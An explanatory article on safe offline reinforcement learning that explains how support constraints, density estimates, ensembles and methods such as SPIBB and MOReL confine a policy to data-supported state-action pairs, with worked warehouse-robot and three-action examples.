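# Safe reinforcement learning by restricting behaviour to data-supported regions

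## What does it mean to keep an agent within its data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, makes a sequence of decisions in some environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Engineers want to use such agents on robots and in hospitals, where bad decisions do damage, and much research goes into preventing that. One group of methods confines the agent to situations and actions that its training data covers well, because what it has learned is least reliable elsewhere. Another group trains a separate program to recognise and block unsafe behaviour.

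### States, actions, rewards and costs

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a mobile robot's position, speed and camera image. An action is what the agent does next. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps states to actions, usually by giving each action a probability. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent aims to maximise the expected total reward over a whole run, with later rewards usually counting slightly less because of a discount factor γ just below 1. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, this setup is called a Markov decision process.

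Reward alone handles safety badly because a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a collision. Designers usually add a second signal, the safety cost, and set it above zero for anything that should not happen. In a constrained Markov decision process, the goal is to find the policy with the most reward among those that keep the cost under a limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which the total cost of a run, averaged over runs, must not exceed a threshold κ.

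A limit on average cost still allows some runs to go badly. If each collision has a cost of 1 and κ is 1, a policy that has no collisions in nine runs and ten in the tenth meets the limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a limit that must hold at every step, such as the maximum torque on a robot arm, where one breach can ruin the hardware. Learning under such hard limits is difficult, so designers often use a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would take the agent outside the permitted region.

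An online learner gathers data by trying actions and observing the results. It would be unacceptable to let a half-trained policy treat patients this way. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed log, such as the treatment histories of past patients. The log is a list of transitions (state, action, reward, next state), and the behaviour policy is the rule, person or program that chose the actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the log does not contain the outcomes of actions the behaviour policy did not take, and that the learner cannot try those actions to find out.

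Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, write down the usual form of the combined problem. The learner maximises expected reward subject to two limits:

expected total cost ≤ κ  and  D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε

Here D measures how much the new policy π differs from the behaviour policy π_β, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The first limit concerns harm and the second concerns data, and satisfying one does not guarantee satisfying the other.

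### Why errors gather away from the data

Training fits a model to examples, and the standard guarantees cover only new inputs from the same source as those examples. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets when it acts. The agent causes much of this shift itself, because behaving differently from the behaviour policy leads it into different situations.

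Even an agent that only imitates its data can drift outside it. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider a policy that copies correct actions and errs with probability ε on states like those in the data. The best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps is proportional to H²ε rather than Hε, because a single mistake can carry the agent into an unfamiliar state, where the error rate ε no longer holds and it may go on making mistakes until the run ends. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, Hε is 0.1 and H²ε is 10. If the learner can visit those unfamiliar states itself and collect the correct actions there, the bound falls to order Hε.

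Optimisation makes matters worse, and the mechanism takes a little arithmetic. Many methods learn a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. They train it by requiring each estimate to match the reward just earned plus the discounted estimate for the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The log supplies s, a, r and the next state s′, but not a′. The maximum runs over every action the agent could take in s′, including those nobody took there.

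Suppose that five actions are available in state s′ and each is worth 5. The log contains many examples of two of them, which the model estimates at 4.9 and 5.1, but none of the other three, which it estimates at 2, 4 and 9. The errors average zero, but the highest estimate is still 9. Training uses that 9 to update the estimate for the preceding state, which is then used to update the one before it, and the finished policy favours the action that was overestimated.

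An online learner would try the action, collect a 5 and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot, so the error stays. Levine and colleagues rank this among the largest obstacles to using such methods on logged data, and they reproduce a 2019 experiment that shows the effect. In it, a standard algorithm trained offline on a simulated running task first improved, then got sharply worse as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the decline, which suggests a cause other than ordinary overfitting. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from this diagnosis and traces the worst overestimates to unfamiliar actions, where epistemic uncertainty (the kind that comes from lack of data) is greatest.

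Agents that plan with a learned model of the environment have the same problem. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) trained such a model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two regions, one of which the car never entered in the images. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped out of it and reappeared somewhere safe. A planner that relied on this prediction would rate the drive as harmless.

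### The supported set and two families of methods

The obvious response is to draw a boundary around the data. Write P(s, a) for the density of the training data at a state-action pair, which is roughly how much of the data lies near that state and that action. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, define the supported set as

D_c = {(s, a) : P(s, a) ≥ c}

that is, all state-action pairs whose data density is at least c. The number c is the support threshold. Pairs inside the set are in-distribution, pairs outside it are out-of-distribution, and raising c shrinks the set.

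The definition concerns state-action pairs because a state can be familiar while an action in it is not, as with hard braking in an aisle where every driver coasted. It also doesn't require the agent to imitate the behaviour policy. In Murphy's example, the behaviour policy chose among its actions at random. All of those actions have support, so a support rule lets the agent always take the best one, whereas a rule that requires closeness to the behaviour policy, like D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε above, can keep it close to random choice. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that support doesn't guarantee accuracy, but defend the condition as simple and widely used.

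Support-based limits apply this boundary directly, either during training or just before each action. The method compares the support for a candidate action with the threshold and rules out or restricts any action that falls short. The true density is unknown, so practical methods use a learned density, a count or a measure of uncertainty instead. An early example, *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019), counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. If the count is below a minimum, the new policy must give the action the same probability as the behaviour policy did. This works without a definition of harm or labelled examples of it.

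The other family learns about harm from labels. Someone marks the logged steps at which a violation occurred, and training on these labels produces a safety critic, a function that estimates whether, or how badly, an action will lead to a violation. The critic needs examples of violations, but careful operators produce few. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robot operators who stop a run just before impact. The log then ends in a state that counts as safe, although a collision was moments away. According to the paper, existing methods often treat all the data as equally safe when they have few or no violations to learn from.

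Many systems combine avoiding hazards with staying close to the data. For example, Keswani and colleagues train a critic for hazards and also penalise actions that differ from the logged ones.

### A warehouse robot on a wet floor

An invented example shows where each family fails. A warehouse robot has a log of 200,000 driving steps, all on dry floors. Staff labelled 400 of these steps as collisions because the robot took the corner by the loading bay at full speed and hit a rack. The support limit requires at least 50 logged steps close to the proposed state and action. Then a pipe leaks and wets part of the floor.

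| Proposed behaviour | Supported? | Harmful? | Support limit | Classifier trained on the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate speed in a dry aisle | Yes | No | Permits, rightly | Permits, rightly |
| Full speed round the loading-bay corner | Yes | Yes | Permits, wrongly | Blocks, rightly |
| Full speed on the wet floor | No | Yes | Blocks, rightly | May well permit, wrongly |
| Crawling across the wet floor | No | No | Blocks, needlessly | Probably permits, without evidence |

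The support limit does not distinguish crashes from safe outcomes, so the 400 crashes at the corner count as 400 data points, well over 50, and help the corner pass. On the wet floor, the classifier fails. The robot has never driven on a wet floor, so no label marks one as unsafe, and a wet straight aisle looks much like the dry ones where full speed ended well. The classifier is itself a learned model, and away from its data its output is no more reliable than the 9 in the arithmetic above.

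The corner error is less serious than it appears in the table. The agent's estimates are fairly reliable inside the supported set, so if its reward or cost records collisions, it will have learned that the corner is a bad choice. A support limit can make learned estimates of harm more reliable, but it cannot supply them. The error matters when the reward omits the damage or when the policy only imitates the logged behaviour.

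Blocking the slow crawl also has a drawback, because the robot stops at the edge of the puddle and the parcels are delayed. If the water spreads under the robot, standing still is also a state-action pair with no data, and a support limit provides no basis for choosing among unsupported actions.

All of this assumes that the robot's sensors detect the water. If the state includes only position and speed, a wet aisle and a dry one are the same state, and the support limit permits full speed on both. Seo and colleagues warn of a related failure in systems that use camera images, where the learned model can map an unfamiliar scene to a familiar internal representation. A check based only on the representation then fails to detect that the scene is unfamiliar.

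### Two meanings of "safe"

People call a state-action pair safe to mean either that the model is reliable there or that no harm happens there. The loading-bay corner is safe only in the first sense, and the slow crawl over the wet floor only in the second.

Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term" and list several uses, from limits on cost to the ability to interrupt an agent. They use it differently, calling a new policy safe if, with high probability, it performs about as well as the old one or better. A policy that is safe in this sense may still hit racks if the old policy did and the reward did not penalise collisions.

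Most work on safety-critical control tries to keep the physical system from falling over or crashing. A learned controller can also exploit errors in its own model, so *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) proposes treating the training data itself as a safety constraint. This proposal addresses reliability, and whether it also prevents harm depends on what the data contains.

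Seo and colleagues apply both requirements at once, counting a situation as a failure if either a classifier trained on labels marks it as one or the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In the warehouse, that rule would block both dangerous actions, the fast corner and the fast drive over the wet floor, but it would still block the slow crawl needlessly.

This ambiguity also affects test results. Kang and colleagues could not directly measure whether a run had stayed in-distribution, so they counted failures, such as a simulated hopping robot falling over, because their data came mostly from states without failures. With such data, the two senses of "safe" nearly coincide, since a robot that keeps to its data also tends to stay upright. If the log contained 400 crashes, a failure count would be a poor measure of whether the robot had left its data.

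## How can a program tell whether the data supports an action?

The true density of the data is unknown, so a support limit has to rely on an estimate. Common estimates use counts, the action's probability under the behaviour policy, a density model, the distance to logged examples, or disagreement among several models. The same action can be supported under one estimate and unsupported under another.

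### Visit counts

The simplest measure of support is N(s, a), the number of times the log contains action a in state s. Laroche and colleagues use this count in their rule, which copies the behaviour policy wherever examples are scarce. Counting needs no model, and the result is easy to interpret. The error of an average over n independent examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 examples give half the error of 25.

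Counting works only if states repeat. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so almost every count is 0 or 1. Designers can sort each quantity into bins, but the number of combinations grows fast. Six quantities with ten bins each make a million cells, and a log of 200,000 steps leaves at least 800,000 of them empty. Wider bins fill sooner, but they may put a safe cornering speed in the same bin as a dangerous one.

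### The probability of an action in a state

Another measure is π_β(a | s), the probability that the behaviour policy picks action a in state s. If nobody recorded the policy, as when the data comes from doctors' decisions, designers train a model to imitate it. The model generalises between similar states, so the exact same state doesn't need to recur in the data.

This probability is a ratio, P(s, a) / P(s), so its estimate is unreliable when the log contains few or no visits to a state. If a state appears once, the action taken there gets an estimated probability of 1/1, the same as an action that people took on all 10,000 visits to some other state. If a state never appears, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. A neural network still outputs a number, but it extrapolates that number from other states. In the warehouse example, drivers usually took straight aisles at full speed, so the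 network may well assign a high probability to full speed on the wet floor too.

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) uses two small decision problems to show this weakness. Algorithms that checked only the action's probability learned from inflated values in rarely visited states. In one problem, success rates fell as the log grew, because a larger log included rare events but only a few examples of each. They recovered once the log was very large. Laroche and colleagues' rule also failed there when it had to estimate the behaviour policy, because it relies on that estimate where examples are few.

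### Joint density of state and action

Liu and colleagues instead apply the threshold to an estimate of P(s, a), the joint density that defines the supported set. This density equals the density of the state times the probability of the action in that state, so every action scores lower in a rare state.

A kernel density estimate places a small hump on every logged example and adds the humps up:

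p̂(x) = (1 / nhᵈ) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

The list x holds the d numbers that describe a state and action, n is the number of examples, K is the shape of the hump, and h is its width. Narrow humps leave gaps between neighbouring examples, and wide ones extend support into regions with no examples. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) lists the choice of width and a large number of dimensions as the method's main weaknesses.

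A related measure that takes less computation, the Mahalanobis distance, is how far a point lies from the average of the data, scaled by the spread in each direction. It suits data that forms a single oval cloud. If a log contains only left and right turns, the average is straight ahead, so driving straight appears to be the best-supported action even though nobody did it.

For images, researchers often use a normalising flow, a neural network that learns an invertible map f from the data to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The density follows from the change-of-variables formula:

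log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term corrects for how much the map stretches or squeezes space around x.

### Distance to the nearest logged examples

A program can also measure how far the proposed state and action lie from the closest example in the log. This avoids the need for a density model but requires a definition of distance. A robot's state mixes metres with metres per second, and switching from metres to centimetres makes differences in position count a hundred times as much. A single sensor glitch in the log can make nearby states and actions look supported when they aren't. Using the distance to the tenth-nearest example reduces that problem.

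Using a small distance to judge whether data supports an action requires a lot of data. In *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) prove how many sampled actions are enough for the balls of radius ε around them to approximate every action the behaviour policy might take in a given state. This number grows at least as fast as (2/ε)ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions of the action. Halving the radius multiplies it by at least 4 for a two-dimensional action and at least 256 for an eight-dimensional one.

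### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models that differ in their random starting points or in the samples of the log they learned from. The program asks each model for a prediction f_k(x) and computes the variance around the average prediction f̄(x):

σ² = (1/M) Σ (f_k(x) − f̄(x))²

M is the number of models. Their predictions agree where there is plenty of data, but may differ where there is none because each model may extrapolate differently. The variance is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, and leave out the random (aleatoric) uncertainty that would remain. For example, after 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, every model predicts heads with a probability close to 50%, so the variance is small even though the next toss is still unpredictable. Similarly, a slippery aisle with 5,000 logged passes has good support even if nobody can predict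 each skid.

Researchers differ on how well this works. *UNIQ* (2026) treats disagreement as a reliable sign of unfamiliar inputs, but warns that its scale depends on the task, so a threshold needs calibration. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that in a toy task where an agent moves along a line, an ensemble often rated unfamiliar state-action pairs as familiar. They argue that ensembles mix up the two kinds of uncertainty. Noise can cause this confusion because each model partly fits the noise in its own sample.

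The toy task may have a simpler explanation. If the next position is just the old position plus the step, every model can learn that rule from part of the line and apply it to the rest, so the models agree and are right even where there is no data. The models are then good enough for predicting movement there, but a value function or a safety critic could still be wrong in the same place. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) points out the same gap in detectors that rely on transition models, because an agent can enter unfamiliar territory where every transition remains predictable.

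*OOD-RL-Bench* compares several of these measures on a simulated lunar lander. The detectors learned from 30 normal runs and then had to recognise nine kinds of fault. The score is the probability that a detector rates a step after the fault as more abnormal than a step from the same stretch of a fault-free run, so guessing would score 0.5. Kernel density averaged 0.73, ensemble disagreement 0.72 and Mahalanobis distance 0.65. Kernel density reached 0.997 when the readings jumped to a new range. The benchmark also includes delayed sensor readings, which density measures should miss because old readings still resemble the normal data.

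The best detector scored 0.87 by comparing the predicted next state with the actual one. A safety filter can't approve an action that way, because the actual next state exists only after the action. The benchmark tests fault detection in one environment, which is quite different from testing whether learned values are reliable. Seo and colleagues come closer to testing that by comparing several measures inside a safety filter.

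### Four constraints on the choice of action

A learning algorithm also needs a rule for what the new policy may do. Mao and colleagues sort existing rules into density, support and sample constraints, and add their own neighbourhood constraint. Their "density constraint" is the earlier limit on the difference between policies, D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε, not a threshold on data density.

Suppose that in one state the behaviour policy steers at about 10° nine times out of ten and at about 20° otherwise. The log contains exactly 10° and 20°, and the best angle is 21°.

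| Constraint | Rule | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Density | D(π, π_β) ≤ ε | Keeps the policy close to the nine-to-one mixture, so mostly 10° |
| Support | π_β(a given s) > ε | Allows 21° if the model of the behaviour policy rates it as likely enough |
| Sample | The log contains a in state s | Allows only 10° and 20° |
| Neighbourhood | a lies within ε of a logged action in state s | With ε = 2°, allows 8–12° and 18–22° |

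The support constraint is the least restrictive of the three established constraints, but it depends on an accurate model of the behaviour policy. It also uses the probability of the action given the state, which has the weakness described above. A sample constraint avoids guessing about unseen actions, but it also prevents the program from trying anything better than the log contains. The neighbourhood constraint allows small departures from logged actions without modelling the behaviour policy. In practice, the radius is larger around logged actions that did worse than average, where there is more to gain from searching.

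The argument against density constraints rests partly on a bound. If the policies differ by at most ε in a suitable sense, then

η(π) ≤ η(π_β) + 2R_max √ε / (1 − γ)²

where η is expected total reward and R_max is the largest possible reward per step. A poor behaviour policy therefore holds the new one back. But with γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the added term is 20,000√ε, while no policy can earn more than 100 in total. The bound says nothing unless ε is below 0.000025, so the experiments carry more weight.

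Mao and colleagues used D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. The table gives the total scores of the algorithms in each group, from lowest to highest.

| Constraint | 15 locomotion datasets | 6 maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Density (3 algorithms) | 975–1,013 | 120–218 |
| Support (3) | 582–1,140 | 142–360 |
| Sample (2) | 1,033–1,041 | 113–392 |
| Neighbourhood (1) | 1,195 | 442 |

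The neighbourhood method also generally scored highest when the researchers mixed expert data with random behaviour or deleted part of the maze data. However, the three support algorithms' scores differ far more from one another than the best of them differs from the neighbourhood method's, so the type of constraint can't explain all of the gap. A cleaner test kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the neighbourhood radius. As the radius grew, performance rose and then fell, and the value estimates sometimes diverged. All these scores measure reward, not safety cost.

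### High likelihood for unfamiliar inputs

A density threshold works only if unfamiliar inputs get low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that unfamiliar inputs can get higher density than familiar ones. They trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on house numbers, where a lower figure means higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the geometric mean density was about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for the house numbers. Two other types of generative model also gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihood.

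Part of the explanation is that a region can have high density but hold very little probability. Suppose nearly all the probability is spread evenly over an interval of width 1, where the density is about 1. The remaining billionth sits in a separate interval of width 10⁻¹⁰, where the density is 10. A log of 200,000 steps would almost certainly contain nothing from the narrow interval, yet judging support by density would make it the best-supported region. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that simple images occupy such thin regions. Their remedy requires both high density and an estimate that the region extends in enough directions to hold a meaningful share of the probability.

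Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, work with an identity for the average gap in log-likelihood between familiar data P and unfamiliar data Q under a model p:

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL measures how badly the model fits each source, and H is entropy, roughly the variety in the data. Even if the model fits P perfectly, the gap is negative when P's entropy exceeds Q's by more than KL(Q‖p). Kim and Yoon's fix adds noise to each input, with more noise for inputs that look unlike stored training examples. The fix worked about equally well when they gave the model only the noise. The comparison with stored examples must therefore be what distinguishes the inputs, which makes the fix closer to a nearest-neighbour measure than to a density estimate.

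The problem persists in newer models. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports it in speech models. It seems much rarer in tables of measurements, which are more like a robot's joint angles and speeds than its camera images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026), a plain likelihood test had the best average score of 14 methods on 47 such datasets. The researchers attribute this to the data having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations, and they note exceptions such as genomic data. They also count a failure as paradoxical only if most other detectors do clearly better. That excludes one dataset on which the likelihood test and most of the others did worse than chance, although a safety filter using the test would still have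 failed there.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise an objection that applies even when the estimated density is exactly right. Let x be a robot's speed as a fraction of its top speed, and suppose the logged speeds have density 2x on the interval from 0 to 1. A support threshold of 0.5 excludes all speeds below 0.25, which make up 6.25% of the data.

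Now record y = x², which is proportional to the robot's kinetic energy. The information is identical, since either number gives the other. To get the new density, divide the old one by the slope of the change:

p(y) = 2x / (dy/dx) = 2x / 2x = 1

The density is 1 everywhere, so the threshold of 0.5 excludes nothing. The filter now permits the slow speeds it blocked before, although the robot and the log are the same. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold either admits every speed or excludes every speed.

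Switching to the coordinate z = x⁴ reverses the ranking. The density becomes 2x / (4x³) = 1 / (2x²), which is 50 at a tenth of top speed and 0.5 at top speed. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, an invertible change of coordinates can give the points almost any chosen densities.

Changing the coordinates that describe the data affects some measures of support but not others. Counts stay the same if the bins are transformed along with the data, and so do the probabilities of a finite set of actions. Distances to neighbours change, so the neighbourhood constraint changes too. The usual divergences behind density constraints, such as KL, stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates.

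One option is to divide the density by a background density that describes what unfamiliar data might look like, so that the slope cancels. With a uniform background over x, the ratio is 2x. In the y coordinate, the density is 1 and the background is 1/(2x), so the ratio is still 2x. Choosing the background still requires a guess about the anomalies. Another option is to use the probability of whole regions, which does not depend on coordinates, but someone must draw the regions.

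An engineer could also answer that a robot's coordinates are not arbitrary. If equal changes in speed affect its handling about equally, speed is a sensible scale, and a threshold on it has a clear meaning. This defence is weaker for systems that measure density in a learned representation of camera images, because training sets the scale and nobody has checked that it suits the purpose.

### Reconstruction error

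Some newer estimators use reconstruction error instead of density. Wang and colleagues use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. The program adds noise to a proposed action, uses the model to restore it, and measures the distance between the original and restored versions. Because the model was trained on logged actions, this distance should be small for familiar actions and large for unfamiliar ones. The cut-off for treating an action as supported is a percentile of the distances on the training data.

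The action model takes the state as an input, so on its own it would be unreliable in states the log doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second model on states alone and apply it to the predicted next state. In their tests on simulated robots, the method detected unfamiliar actions better than an older reconstruction method on every dataset.

Better detection brought only a small gain in reward on nine locomotion datasets, where the full algorithm averaged 93.2 and the closest competitor 93.0. On two tasks with a robot hand, the averages were 83.6 and 72.7, with wide variation between training runs. Reconstruction error is also a distance, so it depends on the units of the action. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is only as good as the diffusion model used to compute it.

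## How does learning from logged data confine a policy, and what does it guarantee?

Once a learning algorithm can measure support, it needs a rule for unsupported actions. It can leave those actions to the behaviour policy, assign them no value, or treat them as the end of the run. Researchers have proved guarantees for all three rules, but these rest on different assumptions and cover reward rather than harm.

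### Three actions and 253 examples

Suppose an agent makes a single decision, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and stops. The log covers three actions.

| Action | Times tried | Average reward | Probability under the behaviour policy | 95% interval for the true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.50–0.70 |
| B | 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.22–1.00 |
| C | 50 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.21–0.59 |

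B has fewer examples than its probability suggests because a disk fault erased most of its entries.

A learner without restrictions compares the averages and always picks B. The intervals, which come from Hoeffding's inequality, show how weak the evidence for that choice is. If n independent results lie between 0 and 1, then with at least 95% probability their average is within

√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the true mean. This half-width is 0.78 for 3 trials, 0.19 for 50 and 0.10 for 200, so B could be the best of the three actions or the worst. The support threshold in this example is 20 trials. At exactly 20 the half-width is still 0.30, so even a supported action can have a rough estimate.

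### Copying the behaviour policy

Laroche and colleagues' counting rule is called SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. The baseline is the behaviour policy, and the program keeps its probability for every state-action pair with a count below the threshold N∧. In each state, the program then gives the total probability of the other actions to the one with the highest estimated value. In the example, B stays at 0.1, A gets 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and C gets nothing. If the task has many steps, the program re-estimates the values under the new policy and repeats the reassignment until nothing changes.

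SPIBB's policy takes B as often as the behaviour policy does, so B's unknown value does not affect the difference between them. If B's true average is q, the behaviour policy earns 0.50 + 0.1q by the log's estimates for A and C, and SPIBB's policy earns 0.54 + 0.1q. Even if both estimates are off by their full half-widths in the wrong direction, the new policy is only about 0.02 worse than the old one, whereas always picking B could be 0.41 worse.

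Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser version, which can lower a rare action's probability but not raise it. If B's three trials had averaged 0.2, the looser version would drop B, while SPIBB would keep B's probability at 0.1. The looser version has no guarantee of improvement, yet it did better in most of their tests. It benefits when the behaviour policy already favours good actions, because an action it seldom takes is then probably a poor one. The advantage disappeared when the researchers collected the log with random actions.

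The main test of SPIBB used a 5 × 5 grid on which moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. It measured the average result and the worst 1% of results after training on many random logs. Unrestricted learning beat the behaviour policy on average but sometimes produced a terrible policy, even from large logs, because a few actions still had only one or two examples. SPIBB's worst results matched or beat the behaviour policy, except that they could fall slightly below it when the threshold was low and the log held only ten runs.

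In randomly generated problems with a nearly optimal behaviour policy, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. When the behaviour policy was poor, almost any change helped, and SPIBB stayed too close to that policy if there was little logged data.

### Assigning rare pairs no value

Liu and colleagues put their density threshold b inside the value update:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max ζ(s′, a′) Q(s′, a′)

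The filter ζ is 1 if the estimated density of the pair is at least b, and 0 otherwise. For problems with a finite number of states, Liu and colleagues suggest b = n₀/n, where n₀ is the number of examples needed for a reliable estimate and n is the size of the log. In the example, b is 20/253, or about 0.08. A (density 0.79) and C (0.20) pass the filter, but B (0.01) fails. The filtered values are 0.6 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C, so the new policy always takes A.

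The filter also changes the values estimated for earlier states. If this decision were part of a longer task, the filtered learner would pass a value of 0.6 back to the preceding state. SPIBB would pass back 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.64, which still includes the unreliable estimate of 1.0 for B, and an unrestricted learner would pass back 1.0.

Zero is a cautious value only if rewards can't be negative. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which action is best, but the filtered values become −0.4 for A, 0 for B and −0.6 for C, so the learner picks B, the action the filter should exclude. The theory assumes all values are at least zero, so designers need to shift the rewards first.

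Two algorithms from 2019, BCQ and BEAR, did much to establish this kind of restriction. In their simplest forms, both learn only from next actions that are probable enough under the behaviour policy, without checking whether the state is rare. To test how much this omission matters, Liu and colleagues added a filter to BCQ that excluded the rarest 2% of states. They trained both versions on 100,000 steps from a simulated hopping robot. Plain BCQ learned a good policy but lost it as training continued, while the filtered version kept its good policy.

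### Ending the run inside a learned model

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) restricts the agent by altering a model of the environment. The model is first trained on the log to predict the next state, and a detector then labels every state-action pair as known or unknown. In the altered model, an unknown pair sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a penalty κ at every step. An ordinary planning algorithm then looks for the best policy in this model. HALT exists only during training, so nothing stops the agent if it reaches an unknown pair in the real environment.

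With κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalties that follow B add up to −0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −9. B's apparent reward of 1.0 can't make up for that, so the planner picks A. The next table shows what each policy would really earn if the estimates for A and C are right.

| Policy | Probability of A, B, C | Reward if B is worth 0.22 | Reward if B is worth 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
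| Unrestricted learner | 0, 1, 0 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| SPIBB | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Density filter | 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| MOReL | 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The density filter and MOReL agree here because they are closely related. Liu and colleagues prove their theorem by adding a hypothetical state that gives zero reward forever, which amounts to HALT without the penalty. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) groups the two methods because both sort state-action pairs into known and unknown. It contrasts them with MOPO, which instead subtracts a penalty from the reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs at unsupported pairs and shows that this is equivalent to planning with a HALT state that gives zero reward.

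In theory, MOReL's detector labels a state-action pair as known only if the model's prediction is guaranteed to be within a distance α of the truth. Nobody can check that for a walking robot, so the practical version trains four networks and labels a pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold. It therefore has the same weaknesses as other ensemble methods.

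The scores below are total rewards on simulated robots, each trained on a log of a million steps from a partly trained policy.

| Robot | BCQ | BEAR | Best earlier method | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,921 | 2,100 | 2,839 | 3,663 |
| Hopper | 1,543 | 0 | 2,774 | 3,642 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,064 | 5,325 | 6,209 | 6,028 |
| Walker | 2,095 | 2,646 | 2,907 | 3,709 |

Some of this success comes from planning with a model, because the same planner did about as well as BCQ and BEAR without HALT. But its performance on three of the robots could then fall sharply after a few hundred updates, and adding HALT made training much steadier. HALT could not make up for a poor log. When the log came from random actions, MOReL's score fell from 3,663 to 1,001 on Ant and from 3,642 to 2,354 on Hopper.

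### Better than the old policy

SPIBB's theorem compares the new policy with the behaviour policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is no more than ζ lower (this ζ is a number, unrelated to the filter above), where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) √((2/N∧) ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)) − estimated improvement

Here V_max is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The theorem assumes that both numbers are finite, that the program has access to the behaviour policy, and that this policy produced the log. The first term is proportional to 1/√N∧, so quadrupling the threshold N∧ halves that term. Raising the threshold also leaves fewer state-action pairs where the new policy may differ from the behaviour policy, which reduces the possible improvement.

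The bound is loose. The 5 × 5 grid has 25 states, 4 actions, a maximum return of 1 and γ = 0.95. With δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 20, the first term is about 128, although no policy there can lose more than 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million examples per state-action pair. SPIBB worked well in tests with thresholds between 5 and 20, so those tests and the cancellation argument are stronger reasons to use it than the size of the bound.

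In practice, the behaviour policy is often unknown. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves bounds for finite problems in which the program estimates the behaviour policy from the log. In the example, the estimated probability of B would be 3/253, or about 0.01, instead of 0.1.

### Best among the covered policies

Liu and colleagues compare the new policy with the best policy that rarely leaves the supported set. If the density estimate is accurate and the function classes are rich enough, the main error term is proportional to

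(U/b) · V_max / ((1 − γ)³ √n)

where U is the highest density that any policy can produce at a single pair. Lowering b brings more policies into the comparison but raises the error. There is also a catch in setting b = n₀/n, because the term then grows in proportion to √n. If a log grows a hundredfold and n₀ stays at 20, the bound becomes ten times looser.

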